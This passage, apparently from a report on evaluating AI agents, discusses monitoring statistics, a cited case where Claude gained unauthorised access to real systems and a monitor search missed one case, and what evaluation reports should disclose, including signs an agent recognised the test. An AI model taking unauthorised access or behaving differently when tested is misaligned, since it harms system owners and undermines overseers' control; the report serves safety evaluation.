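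Monitoring measures the harm rate in everyday work, which the sweep did not estimate. Suppose the agent does 1,000 everyday runs a week with a harm rate of 0.2%. With the scorer's estimated specificity of 97.8%, engineers would have about 24 flagged transcripts to read each week, of which about 2 would be harmful. By the earlier formula, detecting a doubling to 0.4% with 80% power would take about 11,700 runs, or 12 weeks, on each side of the change. Monitoring can therefore detect a sudden large failure quickly, but it needs much longer to detect a modest deterioration.

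Monitoring misses some harm as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth case, which was in a set of transcripts it had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

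Before deployment, the company should decide which events would make it withdraw its approval, such as any irreversible harm or a failed re-test. It should also state the conditions under which its claim holds: "This result applies to the model, gate and instructions listed below, with a person reading a quarter of escalated actions in full. It does not estimate the harm rate in everyday work, and it no longer applies if any of these components changes."

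### What a report should disclose

A reader needs the following to judge a claim about a chosen configuration:

- the exact versions of the model, scaffold, gate and scorer, the dates of the runs, and any exceptions, such as the newer Claude Code release that *Permission Denied* (2026) used for one late-added model
- where the tasks came from, and how they differ from everyday work
- which actions each rate includes, and which actions the oversight never judges
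- every configuration tried, how the evaluator chose the winner, and whether the final runs used fresh tasks
- the number of harmful runs, the total number of runs and the interval, with irreversible harms listed separately
- who or what labelled the runs, and how often those labels were wrong
- which safeguards were on, and any signs that the agent recognised the test
- who paid for the evaluation, and every departure from the original plan
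- how the company will monitor the agent, and what will trigger a re-test or withdraw the approval.
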